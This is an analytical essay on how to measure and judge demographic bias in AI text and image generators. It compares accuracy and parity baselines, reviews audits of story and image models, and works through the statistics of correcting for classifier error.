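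There is no real population to compare with images of an elf queen in a floating city. The user's story or an existing book may determine what she looks like, but otherwise someone has to choose a default. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that looks up demographic statistics for a prompt and, when it finds none it can rely on, uses equal shares across six skin types. They designed this fallback for prompts such as "a smiling person", but it would also apply to the elf queen. Calling the result "unbiased" would claim too much, because equal shares are a chosen default and there is no population for them to represent accurately.

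Fiction can still be unfair in ways that an auditor can measure. Shieh and colleagues also define a subordination ratio, which divides a group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones. In their school stories, for example, a star student helps a struggling one. If 40% of a model's elf servants had dark skin but only 5% of its elf queens did, the ratio would be 8, and computing it would require no real-world population figures. This comparison assumes that skin colour should be unrelated to rank. There might be a good reason for the two to be related in a particular story, but that is a much less plausible explanation for a pattern across thousands of unrelated stories.

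### The case for accuracy, and three objections

There are good reasons to use descriptive accuracy as the standard. Anyone can check a developer's figures against the actual share of nurses who are women, but a developer's idea of a better society is harder to check. Accurate images also keep inequality visible. If every generated boardroom were half female, someone who learned about business from these images could conclude that the inequality had gone away.

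Even a demand for accuracy would require large changes to what models produce. Most of the models in Gupta and Brown's audit showed, in nearly every occupation, a smaller share of women than the actual workforce has.

Engelmann and Susser accept that inaccuracy can be a useful warning sign but deny that it is the underlying problem. Their main objection is that accurate pictures can help sustain injustice. They take an example from Noble's 2013 article *Google Search*. At the time, an image search for doctors returned mostly men, and one for nurses returned mostly women. Both results were roughly accurate for the United States. Engelmann and Susser argue that they still reinforced an association between women and lower-status work, so there is a case for showing a more even mix, though they say there are also reasonable arguments against it.

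Another objection is that someone has to decide what an accurate picture of a group is, and it is unclear who has the right to. Many developers now consult the communities concerned, which Engelmann and Susser welcome. But a developer may still choose whom to invite, what they can discuss and whether their answers change the model.

The underlying problem is that groups have no fixed boundaries. People migrate, marry across groups and disagree with their relatives about what their traditions require, but a training target has to use one fixed version of the group. Common training methods turn the judgements of many annotators into a single numerical score, so even a diverse panel can produce one average portrait. Engelmann and Susser worry that such a portrait would favour a group's more powerful members and put pressure on the others to conform.

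The objections about authority and boundaries are most convincing for pictures of culture, such as a "traditional" wedding, because no agency collects statistics on what one looks like. They are weaker for the nurse example, because few people doubt that most nurses are women, even though statistical agencies make contestable decisions about categories. The objection from injustice applies directly to the nurse example, and would still apply if the statistics were perfect.

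### Taking part as equals

Engelmann and Susser's alternative comes from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. She holds that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that a society must be organised so that all its adults can deal with each other "as peers". For this, people need enough material resources to take part independently, and their society's established norms must not systematically devalue some kinds of people. Money alone doesn't guarantee the second condition, as in Fraser's example of a Black banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to stop for him.

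Fraser's test for a generated picture is whether it helps or hinders people in taking part in society as equals. A picture of a group would be unjust if it helped lower the group's status, whether or not the picture was accurate. The test also limits what a group may demand, because a remedy must not subordinate anyone else, inside the group or outside it. White supremacists cannot base a demand on the claim that living alongside other races injures their self-esteem, and a religious minority cannot demand recognition for practices that deny women equal standing.

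The test improves on accuracy by explaining why some disparities matter more than others. A generator could underrepresent left-handed nurses as much as it does male nurses, but it is hard to see whose standing would suffer from the lack of left-handed nurses. An auditor using the test would also look at things that a share leaves out, such as what the 90 women are doing and whether the pictures that include a doctor always show a man giving the instructions.

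But it does not tell a developer what share of women to aim for. Showing more male nurses might weaken the idea that caring is women's work, but it might also make nursing look more prestigious only because men do it. A supporter of parity could argue for 87%, 70% or 50% women, and would need evidence about how each affects people. Fraser would not see this as a defect. She writes that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", and Engelmann and Susser conclude that the public has to debate the question.

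That is a reasonable account of how a society should decide, but it is hard for a developer to apply. An image generator depicts some share of nurses as women from the day it is released, before any public debate has finished. It may also have users in a hundred countries, whose publics would reach different conclusions. Engelmann and Susser do not describe how to turn such a debate into a setting for the generator.

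Nizam and Davis's more modest solution is to make the choice of target visible. Their system lets the user select equal shares, real-world statistics or some other target, records the source of any figures, and rewrites the prompt to request pictures of each group in the right numbers. An auditor can then compare the result with the declared target. This makes it easier to debate the target but does not settle which one is right, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that a user could declare a biased target.

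Checking the result can also be difficult. Workforce targets use racial categories, but Nizam and Davis measure skin tone because race cannot be reliably determined from a face. Skin tone does not correspond exactly to race, so they can report only whether skin tones shifted in the expected direction.

### What defenders of accuracy can reply

A defender of accuracy can start with Noble's example. Women currently make up 41.7% of American physicians, not counting a few specialties, such as surgery, that are listed separately. A generator that matched this figure would show about four women in every ten doctors, and people who regularly saw those pictures would find it hard to keep thinking of doctors as men. Much of the damage that critics attribute to accuracy may come from exaggeration, as when a group that makes up a modest majority of the workforce fills nearly the whole first page of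 results.

The defender can also use the other two objections against those who raise them. If nobody has clear authority to say what a group is like, it is not obvious who has the authority to say what would raise its standing. And if groups have no fixed boundaries, it is hard to establish whose participation a picture has hindered. A published workforce figure at least comes from a public body with a known method. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of public opinion in Germany and the United States, sets out the argument for showing the world as it should be, but predicts that not everyone will want AI to do this and raises the question of who would decide.

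Reliability is probably the best argument on this side. People use these systems to find out about things they have not seen. If a developer adjusts some pictures for good reasons and does not say which, a user cannot tell whether a surprising picture is meant to inform or to encourage, and may stop believing even the accurate ones. Engelmann and Susser themselves list reliability and trust among the values that a deliberately inaccurate picture might sacrifice. *FairImagen* (2025), which describes a method for diversifying generated pictures, warns that overcorrection can undermine user trust.

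But that warning is about prompts with a historically fixed answer, and the argument weakens as prompts become less factual. A picture of a male nurse isn't false, because male nurses exist. One picture also tells a user nothing about the proportion of nurses who are men, and the user would need dozens to notice the difference between 70% and 87%. For the elf queen, there are no facts to get wrong. Accuracy is therefore a good rule for history and for anything a user would reasonably take as information about a population, but it is less useful for stock illustrations and barely applies to fantasy.

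The disagreement also matters less for extreme results. If the model had drawn 100 women out of 100 nurses, men would have a ratio of zero on every baseline in the table. A model that drew men at their rate in the American nursing workforce would produce such a set only about once in 800,000 attempts. An auditor could therefore criticise the model without first deciding between accuracy and equality. With 90 women, the auditor would have to decide, and a developer who left the model unchanged would be choosing to keep the share of women at 90%.

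## What audits of recent systems have found

Audits of real systems have found much wider gaps than the one in the nurse example, and some of them would count as under-representation on any plausible baseline. The audits also found that models skew in different directions, and that changing one word of the prompt can reverse a skew.

### Animal stories with hardly any females

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six language models the start of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. The text doesn't indicate the animal's sex. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and it was going to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The researchers ran each combination of animal and destination 50 times with each model at each of two or three temperatures (settings for how random the output is), which produced 23,800 stories.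 They then used software to pick out the pronouns that referred to the animal.

In 57.2% of the stories, the animal was called "it" or had no pronoun. The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%, and more than half of the females were cats. Only 8 of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear.

For comparison, Finkley and colleagues used an earlier survey in which 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism site, continued almost the same text. The last column of the table gives the female share of the animals, excluding neutral ones.

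| Author of the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

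People favoured male animals by about three to one, and the models by nearly nineteen to one. Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female, but this compares the models' stories in all four settings with human stories about the river only. In the river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, which makes the models closer to five times less likely. The survey's respondents were volunteers, not a sample of the public.

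The cause is uncertain. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh said "our hypothesis" is that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. She added that outsiders "can only poke at" models whose workings are mostly secret.

The results only partly fit this hypothesis, so neutral wording can't be the whole explanation. In the river stories, the models produced about four-fifths as many males as people did but only about a fifth as many females, which is consistent with "it" replacing "she" far more often than "he". But OLMo 3, which used neutral wording the most, had nearly the same balance of males and females as people when it gave an animal a sex. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used neutral wording less than people did and still produced almost no females.

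### Four ways to ask for a person

A photorealistic picture of a person is harder to make gender-neutral, because most faces look either male or female. Balestri audited the late January 2026 versions of two image generators, using 1,600 pictures from each. Women made up 93.7% of the pictures from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 29.4% of those from GPT Image 1.5. Software classified the faces, which introduces some error.

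GPT Image 1.5 was also very sensitive to wording. Men made up 99.2% of its pictures of "a human being", 92.0% of "an individual", 63.7% of "a person" and 27.5% of "someone", though most users would treat these as the same request. Men never made up more than 13.5% of Gemini's pictures. Pooling the two models gives 61.5% women, which looks fairly balanced but does not describe either model.

The models' results were much more similar on race, since nearly everyone in both sets looked white. The software classified nobody in Gemini's set as Black or Asian, and in GPT's set it classified 38 people as Black and 6 as Asian. Balestri did not compare these figures with any population, and it is hard to say which population "a person" refers to. But most of the world's people live in Asia, and no large country's population comes close to matching both models' output.

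Gupta and Brown examined whether image generators become fairer over time. They compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, using 20 occupations and five wordings of each prompt. Of the 8,000 pictures, 76.4% showed men, as did 57.6% of the pictures for ten occupations that the researchers classed as historically female. About four in five American social workers are women, but women made up only 20% to 29% of the social workers pictured by the first three versions.

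The share of men was 77.0% in SD 1.5, the oldest version, and 77.3% in SD 2.1. It rose to 81.0% in SDXL and fell to 70.1% in SD 3 Medium, the newest. Whether the newest version was fairer than the oldest depends on the baseline. The average shortfall of women relative to the American workforce shrank from 27.1 to 20.4 percentage points, but the average distance from an even split hardly changed, going from 28.9 to 29.1 points.

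The results for pilots help explain the difference. Women are 9% of American pilots. They were 12% to 20% of the pilots drawn by the three older versions and 2% of those drawn by SD 3 Medium. The newer model's result is much further from an even split, but both results are fairly close to the workforce share. SD 3 Medium also drew many more women as teachers and social workers, which is an improvement measured against either baseline. The paper's title, *Newer Is Not Fairer*, therefore summarizes the results well only if fairness means equal shares.

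Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1, but on only five occupations, with one prompt wording and 20 pictures for each. The margin of error for one occupation is about 20 points either way. They report that 68.5% of these pictures showed men, but 100 pictures can't produce a half percent, and their results for the five occupations average 70%. The Stable Diffusion models produced 84.5% men for the same occupations. This gap justifies a proper comparison but doesn't establish that OpenAI's model was fairer, especially since the researchers picked the five occupations after seeing where the other models did badly.

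### Who gets which part

A character can appear often and still nearly always be the one who needs help. To study this, Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of 100 words or fewer from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Half of the 100 prompts put one character in a stronger position than another. The researchers estimated each character's race from their first name, mostly using Florida voter records.

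In the stories without a difference in power, white characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and on whether the story was about school, work or relationships. White people were about 59% of the American population. Every other racial group typically appeared at 0.22 to 0.66 times its share of the population.

Other groups appeared far more often when a prompt called for someone in difficulty. In the school stories, a character named Maria was the star student 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times. There were 75,000 stories of this type, so nearly one in five struggling students was named Maria. Sarah was the star student 10,925 times and the struggling student 5,939 times. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in Spanish, even though she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language.

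In their published abstract, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude portrayed Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. The exact ratio means little, because a second star student named Juan would have halved it. The pattern is still convincing because it recurs across many names and all five models.

Images that tell a story can also show stereotypes in who does what. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, that describe two people without saying which of them did something. In one, either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help with an event. The researchers asked six image models for a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic of each scene. They labelled about 2,400 of the images by hand as following the stereotype, reversing it or leaving unclear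 which person was responsible.

The four commercial models, which included GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, followed the stereotype in 25.9% of photos. The rate was 9.6 points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but their figures seem to support a weaker conclusion. A comic has to show who did what, and in English the models' choices were split almost evenly. About 42% of the English comics followed the stereotype and 17% left the matter open, so about 41% must have reversed it. The Korean comics did lean towards the stereotype, by about 46% to 34%.

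The stronger evidence is in how the comics explain events. When the truck driver failed to help, the images showed him as confused or incompetent, whereas the optometrist failed because of a heavy workload. Even if both failed equally often, the set would still flatter the optometrist, and a count of who failed would miss this.

The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, left the matter unresolved in 93.6% of cases. Park and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to draw what the prompts described, which means a model can get a low bias score because it follows prompts poorly.

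### Caste, religion and local knowledge

Most audits count sex and race in categories familiar to Americans. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhury and colleagues instead had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked it to mention caste where relevant. The researchers read and coded every story, then compared the results with India's 2011 census.

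With a plain prompt, the stories heavily over-represented the "General" castes, the usually more privileged groups outside the government's affirmative-action categories. Their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. The stories also over-represented Hindus in all four states and for all three events.

Seth and colleagues also showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. In some cases this removed the skew, and in others it overcorrected. After a request for another birth story, the General castes fell below their real share in Rajasthan and Odisha but stayed above it in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. The overrepresentation of Hindus barely changed outside Odisha. There, the prompts produced more stories about "tribal" rituals, usually without naming a tribe, and 18.2% of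 the caste names in the Odisha stories were made up.

The weddings went against expectation. Marriages between castes are still taboo in many Indian families, but they were far more common in the stories than in life. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may pick the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately. If group $i$ has share $p_i$, the chance that two independent picks differ is

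$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

If three groups made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population and people were paired at random, 62% of couples would be mixed. The rates of mixed couples in the stories were mostly close to what random pairing predicts. An apparently progressive result may therefore come from ignoring how people choose whom to marry.

Seth and colleagues also argue that the model is "winner-take-all", meaning that it turns a modest majority in its training data into near-total dominance in its output. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because they could not inspect the training data.

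A census can reveal that a group is missing, but not that a picture of a festival is wrong. *PLACES*, a project led by Google DeepMind, relied on people who would notice such errors. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 500 students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, Karnataka and Punjab. The students did "red teaming", which means trying to make a system fail. They wrote prompts, looked at 12 pictures from a pool of seven models, and submitted any they considered harmful, with an explanation. The project collected 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures.

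A Ghanaian participant asked for a picture of an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are a West African people, but the picture showed a white man operating on a sheep. Other pictures showed the Hindu goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of her veena, and made the festival of Diwali look like Holi. Requests for ordinary streets, homes and workplaces produced pictures of poverty and dirt. An auditor counting men and women would not find these examples of erasure and demeaning.

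Standard tools missed many of these harms. ShieldGemma 2, an image safety filter, passed 55.5% of the submitted pictures. It checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so a picture of a goddess with a guitar should pass. The pass rate therefore reflects what such filters cover more than how accurate they are. An earlier online red-teaming contest, with over half its participants in North America, had only 83 prompts in common with the more than 20,000 in *PLACES*.

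*PLACES* can't show how often the models fail, because the students submitted only failures. Some submissions are also debatable. One prompt was for a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque, which some would see as a provocation and others as a sign of good relations. In other cases, such as a request for Muslims gambling in Mecca, the offence was already in the prompt. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond when local norms differ from a developer's rules.

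### Agreements, conflicts and superseded models

The most consistent finding is that when a prompt doesn't specify a person's group, models tend to depict someone from a group that already has high status. White people dominated both Balestri's pictures and the American stories, while Hindus and the General castes dominated the Indian stories. Newer or more commercial models are not always better in this respect. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than two rival models did, and produced people with lighter and more uniform skin tones.

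Findings about sex conflict much more. Women were scarce in the Stable Diffusion pictures but dominant in Gemini's, and Shieh and colleagues found female characters slightly over-represented, with a ratio of 1.07. Female animals were almost absent. This may be partly because developers have worked on familiar complaints about human characters and occupations but not on animal characters, as Finkley and colleagues suspected before they ran their study. "AI under-represents women" is too general a claim, and an auditor has to name the model, the task and preferably the exact prompt.

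For the same reason, a single ranking of models from most to least biased would be misleading. OLMo 3 had the fewest male animals, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most female ones. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reports a similar problem on a larger scale, using ten tests on ten leading models.

Many of the models in these audits are now old. The five that Shieh and colleagues tested date from 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo and the generators used in *PLACES* are also several generations behind. Even the recent studies tested models that already have successors. GPT Image 2 has replaced GPT Image 1.5, and Nano Banana 2 has replaced the Gemini image model that Balestri tested. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have followed two of the models that wrote the animal stories.

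An old percentage is poor evidence about a new model, since updates have moved results both ways. The share of male animals rose from 40.2% with GPT-4o to 65.2% with GPT-5.1, while the share of men in Stable Diffusion's pictures fell by 11 percentage points between SDXL and SD 3 Medium. Old models stay in use, though, particularly downloadable ones. Gupta and Brown describe SDXL, the most male-skewed of the four models they studied, as one of the most widely adopted.

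The newest image models that Park and colleagues tested were available by June 2026. Alvero and colleagues studied 51,300 images from generators released between 2022 and 2026, also including GPT Image 2, along with Midjourney v8. For newer models, the older audits are most useful as a list of things to check, such as who appears when the prompt names nobody, who is shown needing help, and whether a goddess is shown with the right instrument.

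## Why accuracy gaps are easier to measure

Checking a new model for these patterns takes more judgement than checking a face-recognition program for an accuracy gap. Measuring an accuracy gap requires a defined task, a correct answer for each case, known group membership and countable errors. *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial software that classifies faces as male or female, came close to having all four. As Balestri recounts, the software made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. A follow-up audit found that the companies had updated their software and substantially narrowed the gap. They could do this without first settling what kind of harm the errors caused.

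### Many acceptable answers

Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* that fairness measures for classifiers do not carry over to generators because a generator's task is open-ended. Software that sorts faces has one task, but many different images can respect the intent of a user who requests "a photo of a doctor", so there is rarely a single correct result to score against.

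When a prompt has no single correct answer, an auditor cannot find the problem by marking pictures one at a time. Suppose a model draws a thousand doctors, all of them men. Each picture is an acceptable answer to the prompt, so the model scores 100%. As with the forty male GPs, the problem is visible only across the whole set. No single picture left women out, so nobody can point to a specific mistake the way someone can when software mislabels them.

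Some generated pictures contain plain errors. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "fidelity bias" for cases where a model follows equivalent prompts less accurately for some groups than for others. One example is the request for an Ewe surgeon that produced a white man operating on a sheep. Hao and colleagues suggest checking whether a system completes requests for non-Western clothing as often as requests for Western clothing. An auditor can count these accuracy gaps much as with a classifier. But they concern details the prompt specified, and most of the audits looked at details it left open.

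Software that writes captions for photographs is an intermediate case, because each caption can be checked against its photograph. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) compared labels and captions written by people with those produced by software. An auditor can find a demeaning word by reading the caption alone, but needs a record of who was in the photograph to find out that the caption has left someone out. The comparison can also help locate the fault. If the software's labels include a person whom its caption omits, the fault is not in the image-recognition part.

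Errors in depiction are also hard to count. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) examined videos made by OpenAI's Sora 2. Two coders always agreed about the gender of the figures, but they agreed about race in only 68% of cases and about apparent socioeconomic status in 56%. The researchers dropped both from their analysis, along with facial expression. A video could stereotype people with depression through any of these features, but the study could not measure them reliably.

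Hao and colleagues accept that stereotypes remain hard to measure. As a partial substitute, they suggest calculating how much more often a word and a type of image occur together than chance would predict. This is easy to compute, but someone still has to decide which associations are harmful. For example, "menorah" and pictures of Jewish families presumably occur together more often than chance would predict, but that association isn't necessarily harmful.

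### The choice of prompts

People who test a classifier also choose their test cases, and an easy set of photographs can hide a gap. With a generator, though, changing the prompt can reverse the result. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had online workers label about 2,000 faces that Stable Diffusion generated from four neutral prompts. Women made up 18.6% of the faces for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person".

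The average of the four is 30.6%, which suggests a strong male skew. But if most users type "a person", the model gives them slightly more women than men. An auditor who wants to know what users typically see has to weight each prompt by how often people use it, and usually only the company has those figures. GPT Image 1.5 also drew far more men for "an individual" than for "a person", so the difference is not limited to one old model.

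Small changes in wording matter for occupations too. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses software to search for prompts that increase the skew. The search worked mainly by adding words that the image model associates with men. Such a search is useful for finding out how skewed a model can become, but it gives a poor estimate of what an ordinary user gets.

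Text has the same problem. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) examines which pronouns language models use for a person described with a trait such as a moustache or long hair. It tests four versions of each prompt, with and without instructions and with and without an explicit mention of gender, because the testing scenario may change the bias a model displays.

### How classifier errors distort a share

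People in real photographs can be asked which groups they belong to. This isn't possible for the figures in generated images, which *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) points out "have no inherent gender or ethnicity". Large audits therefore rely on a classifier to label the images, and its mistakes affect the results.

Let $p$ be the true share of a group in the pictures, meaning the share that careful human viewers would report. The classifier correctly detects a proportion $s$ of the group's members and wrongly assigns a proportion $f$ of everyone else to the group. The share that the auditor observes is then

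$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the faces that belong to a group ($s = 0.95$) and wrongly assigns 10% of other faces to it ($f = 0.10$). If 100 of 1,000 faces belong to the group, the classifier finds 95 of them and wrongly adds 90 of the other 900, so a true share of 10% appears as 18.5%. If only 20 faces belong to the group, it finds 19 and wrongly adds 98, so 2% appears as 11.7%. A group that makes up 12% of the population but only 2% of the faces would therefore appear to be represented almost in proportion to its population.

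The classifier overstates shares below $p = f/(1-s+f)$, which is two-thirds in this example, and understates shares above it, so a true share of 90% appears as 86.5%. It also makes differences look smaller. A fix that raised a group's share from 2% to 10% would appear to add 6.8 percentage points, not 8.

If the auditor knows $s$ and $f$, the correction takes two steps. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $q = f + (s-f)\,p$, and solving for $p$ gives

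$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

For an observed share of 18.5%, this is 0.085 divided by 0.85, or 10%.

The correction fails when $s = f$. The classifier then assigns members and non-members to the group at the same rate, so the observed share is always $f$ and contains no information about $p$. When $s$ is only slightly larger than $f$, the formula gives an answer but magnifies any sampling error. With 400 pictures, an observed share of 11.7% has a margin of error of about 3.2 points. Dividing by $s - f = 0.85$ raises the margin to 3.7 points, but if $s - f$ were 0.3, the margin would be more than 10 points.

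Wrong values of $s$ and $f$ also distort the corrected share, particularly for small groups. Suppose an auditor assumes that $f$ is 10% when it is really 12%. A true share of 2% then comes out as 4.3% after the correction. If $f$ is really 8%, the corrected share is slightly below zero, which is impossible.

Classifier error is a much weaker objection to extreme results. Balestri's software classified more than 96% of the faces as white. If the true figure had been 60%, the software would have had to label at least 90% of the non-white faces as white. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of generated faces that show emotions, makes a similar argument about its own large racial disparities. Classifier error still needs to be checked separately for each measure, because that audit's attractiveness classifier was wrong about 23% of female faces and only 9% of male ones.

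### CLEAM and later corrections

Teo and colleagues introduced this correction to research on generative models with a method called Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM). To test it, they needed the true shares, so online workers also labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two older face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin.

Women made up 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% estimated 61.0%, mainly because it mislabelled 5.3% of the women but only 1.7% of the men. The CLEAM correction raised the estimate to 63.8%, reducing the error relative to the true share from 4.98% to 0.62%. For the Stable Diffusion faces, the classifier was CLIP, which matches images with text and was 98.7% accurate on average. It still estimated the share of women for the prompt "an individual" at 20.3%, when the true share was 18.6%. The correction lowered the estimate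 to 18.7%.

Teo and colleagues add that some published methods for making generators fairer reported relative improvements of 2.35% or less, which is smaller than the measurement errors they found. This is a good reason to check those results, but it does not refute them. If a classifier has the same error rates on two models' pictures, the observed difference between the models' shares is the true difference multiplied by $s - f$, so it is too small but has the correct sign.

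Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. They apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. CLEAM treats $s$ and $f$ as fixed, but Lee and colleagues' confidence interval also allows for uncertainty about both. That uncertainty can be large. In one of their examples, a researcher with unlimited machine-graded answers would still need about 200 human-labelled ones to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

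Correcting a measurement with error rates from a different model can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used AI judges to grade two language models' answers to test questions. For biology questions, one judge's value of $s - f$ was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one of the two subjects tested, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An image auditor takes the same risk by measuring a classifier's error rates on one generator's faces and using them to correct results for another's.

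Some recent work on image generators does check its classifiers. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three of them on 1,832 faces from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", treating the group named in the prompt as the correct label. This takes little effort, but a generator may exaggerate the named group's features, which would make those faces easier to classify than faces in an ordinary audit. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports balanced accuracies of 0.77 and 0.81 for two ways of classifying people. Balanced accuracy is the proportion of each category labeled correctly, averaged over the categories, so these tools mislabel about one person in five.

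The choice of tool can also determine which groups an audit covers. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) compared three classifiers, then dropped two racial categories and kept only white, Black, Asian and Indian. A correction formula cannot recover a group's share if the audit no longer counts that group.

### Judging identity from appearance

A correction can at best reproduce what human labellers would have said, and they often disagree. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, built classifiers to label nearly 200 million depictions of people in a large collection of captioned web images. They also asked two people to label 648 of the images. Agreement on race and ethnicity, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 between people and the classifier. The classifier therefore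 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Disagreement was high over who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but Balestri notes that lighting, cameras and backgrounds can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the ten-point Monk scale. Image generators often add warm or cinematic light, so two pictures of equally dark skin can produce different readings.

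There is also an ethical objection to software that sorts people by appearance. It denies them the chance to identify themselves, which Katzman and colleagues list as a harm. Software with only two genders also leaves out non-binary people. The objection applies only partly to generated faces, because an invented person has no identity to get wrong, but the same classifiers also work on photographs of real people. Girrbach and colleagues therefore release their classifiers and their gender and race labels only on request, and say that they do not intend the labels for surveillance or profiling.

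These labels are best read as a record of how viewers are likely to see a picture. That is useful because a medical student who looks at pictures of forty GPs and sees forty men is responding to their appearance. The labellers should therefore resemble the intended viewers, since people in Lagos and Los Angeles may see the same face differently.

Luccioni and colleagues tried to audit image generators without assigning identities to the figures in the pictures. They made 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that named genders and ethnic groups, and software sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then looked at which clusters the pictures of 146 professions resembled. If nearly all the pictures of a profession resemble only a few clusters, the model shows little variety. But the clusters depend on how the models draw each named group, so someone who did not look the way a model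 draws her group would probably end up in the wrong cluster.

Measuring accuracy gaps also depends on contested labels. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that the "Male" label in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, records appearance, not how the people describe themselves. Teo and colleagues used a version of this collection to measure CLIP's error rates. In Wang and colleagues' data, people labeled gender and skin tone by judging the largest figure in each photograph, and some of the human-written captions were poor. Testers also choose which photographs to include, and Katzman and colleagues note that partly hidden faces may cause a gap.

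Measuring an accuracy gap therefore also requires judgement, but the disputes are easier to isolate. Two people who disagree about a label can look at the same photograph, change the label and recalculate the gap. Looking at a photograph would not help them settle a disagreement about what share of doctors should be women.

### Amplification or mismatch?

An auditor can avoid that dispute by asking only whether a model exaggerates a skew in its training data. This still requires a comparison of like with like. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures and subtracted the same distance for the training pictures:

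$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|.$$

$G$ and $T$ are the percentages of women in the generated and the training pictures. In the paper's example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so $A$ is 15 percentage points, and the model seems to have made the skew much worse.

However, people who write captions tend to mention a person's sex when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions stated the person's sex for 68% of pictures of female mechanics and 30% of pictures of male mechanics. The test prompts never stated it. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions also left it out, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's pictures, so $A$ is zero for that comparison.

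For 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues then made the captions and prompts more similar to each other. The apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrank at each step.

| What they compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Test prompts with any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Test prompts with captions that do not state the person's sex | 8.66 |
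| Test prompts with the most similarly worded captions | 6.76 |
| Test prompts with captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is a lower bound because many captions state the person's sex, and the model nearly always drew what they stated. For captions that did not mention sex, amplification averaged 2.05 points. Some amplification may therefore be real, but most of the original 12.57 points probably came from the mismatch.

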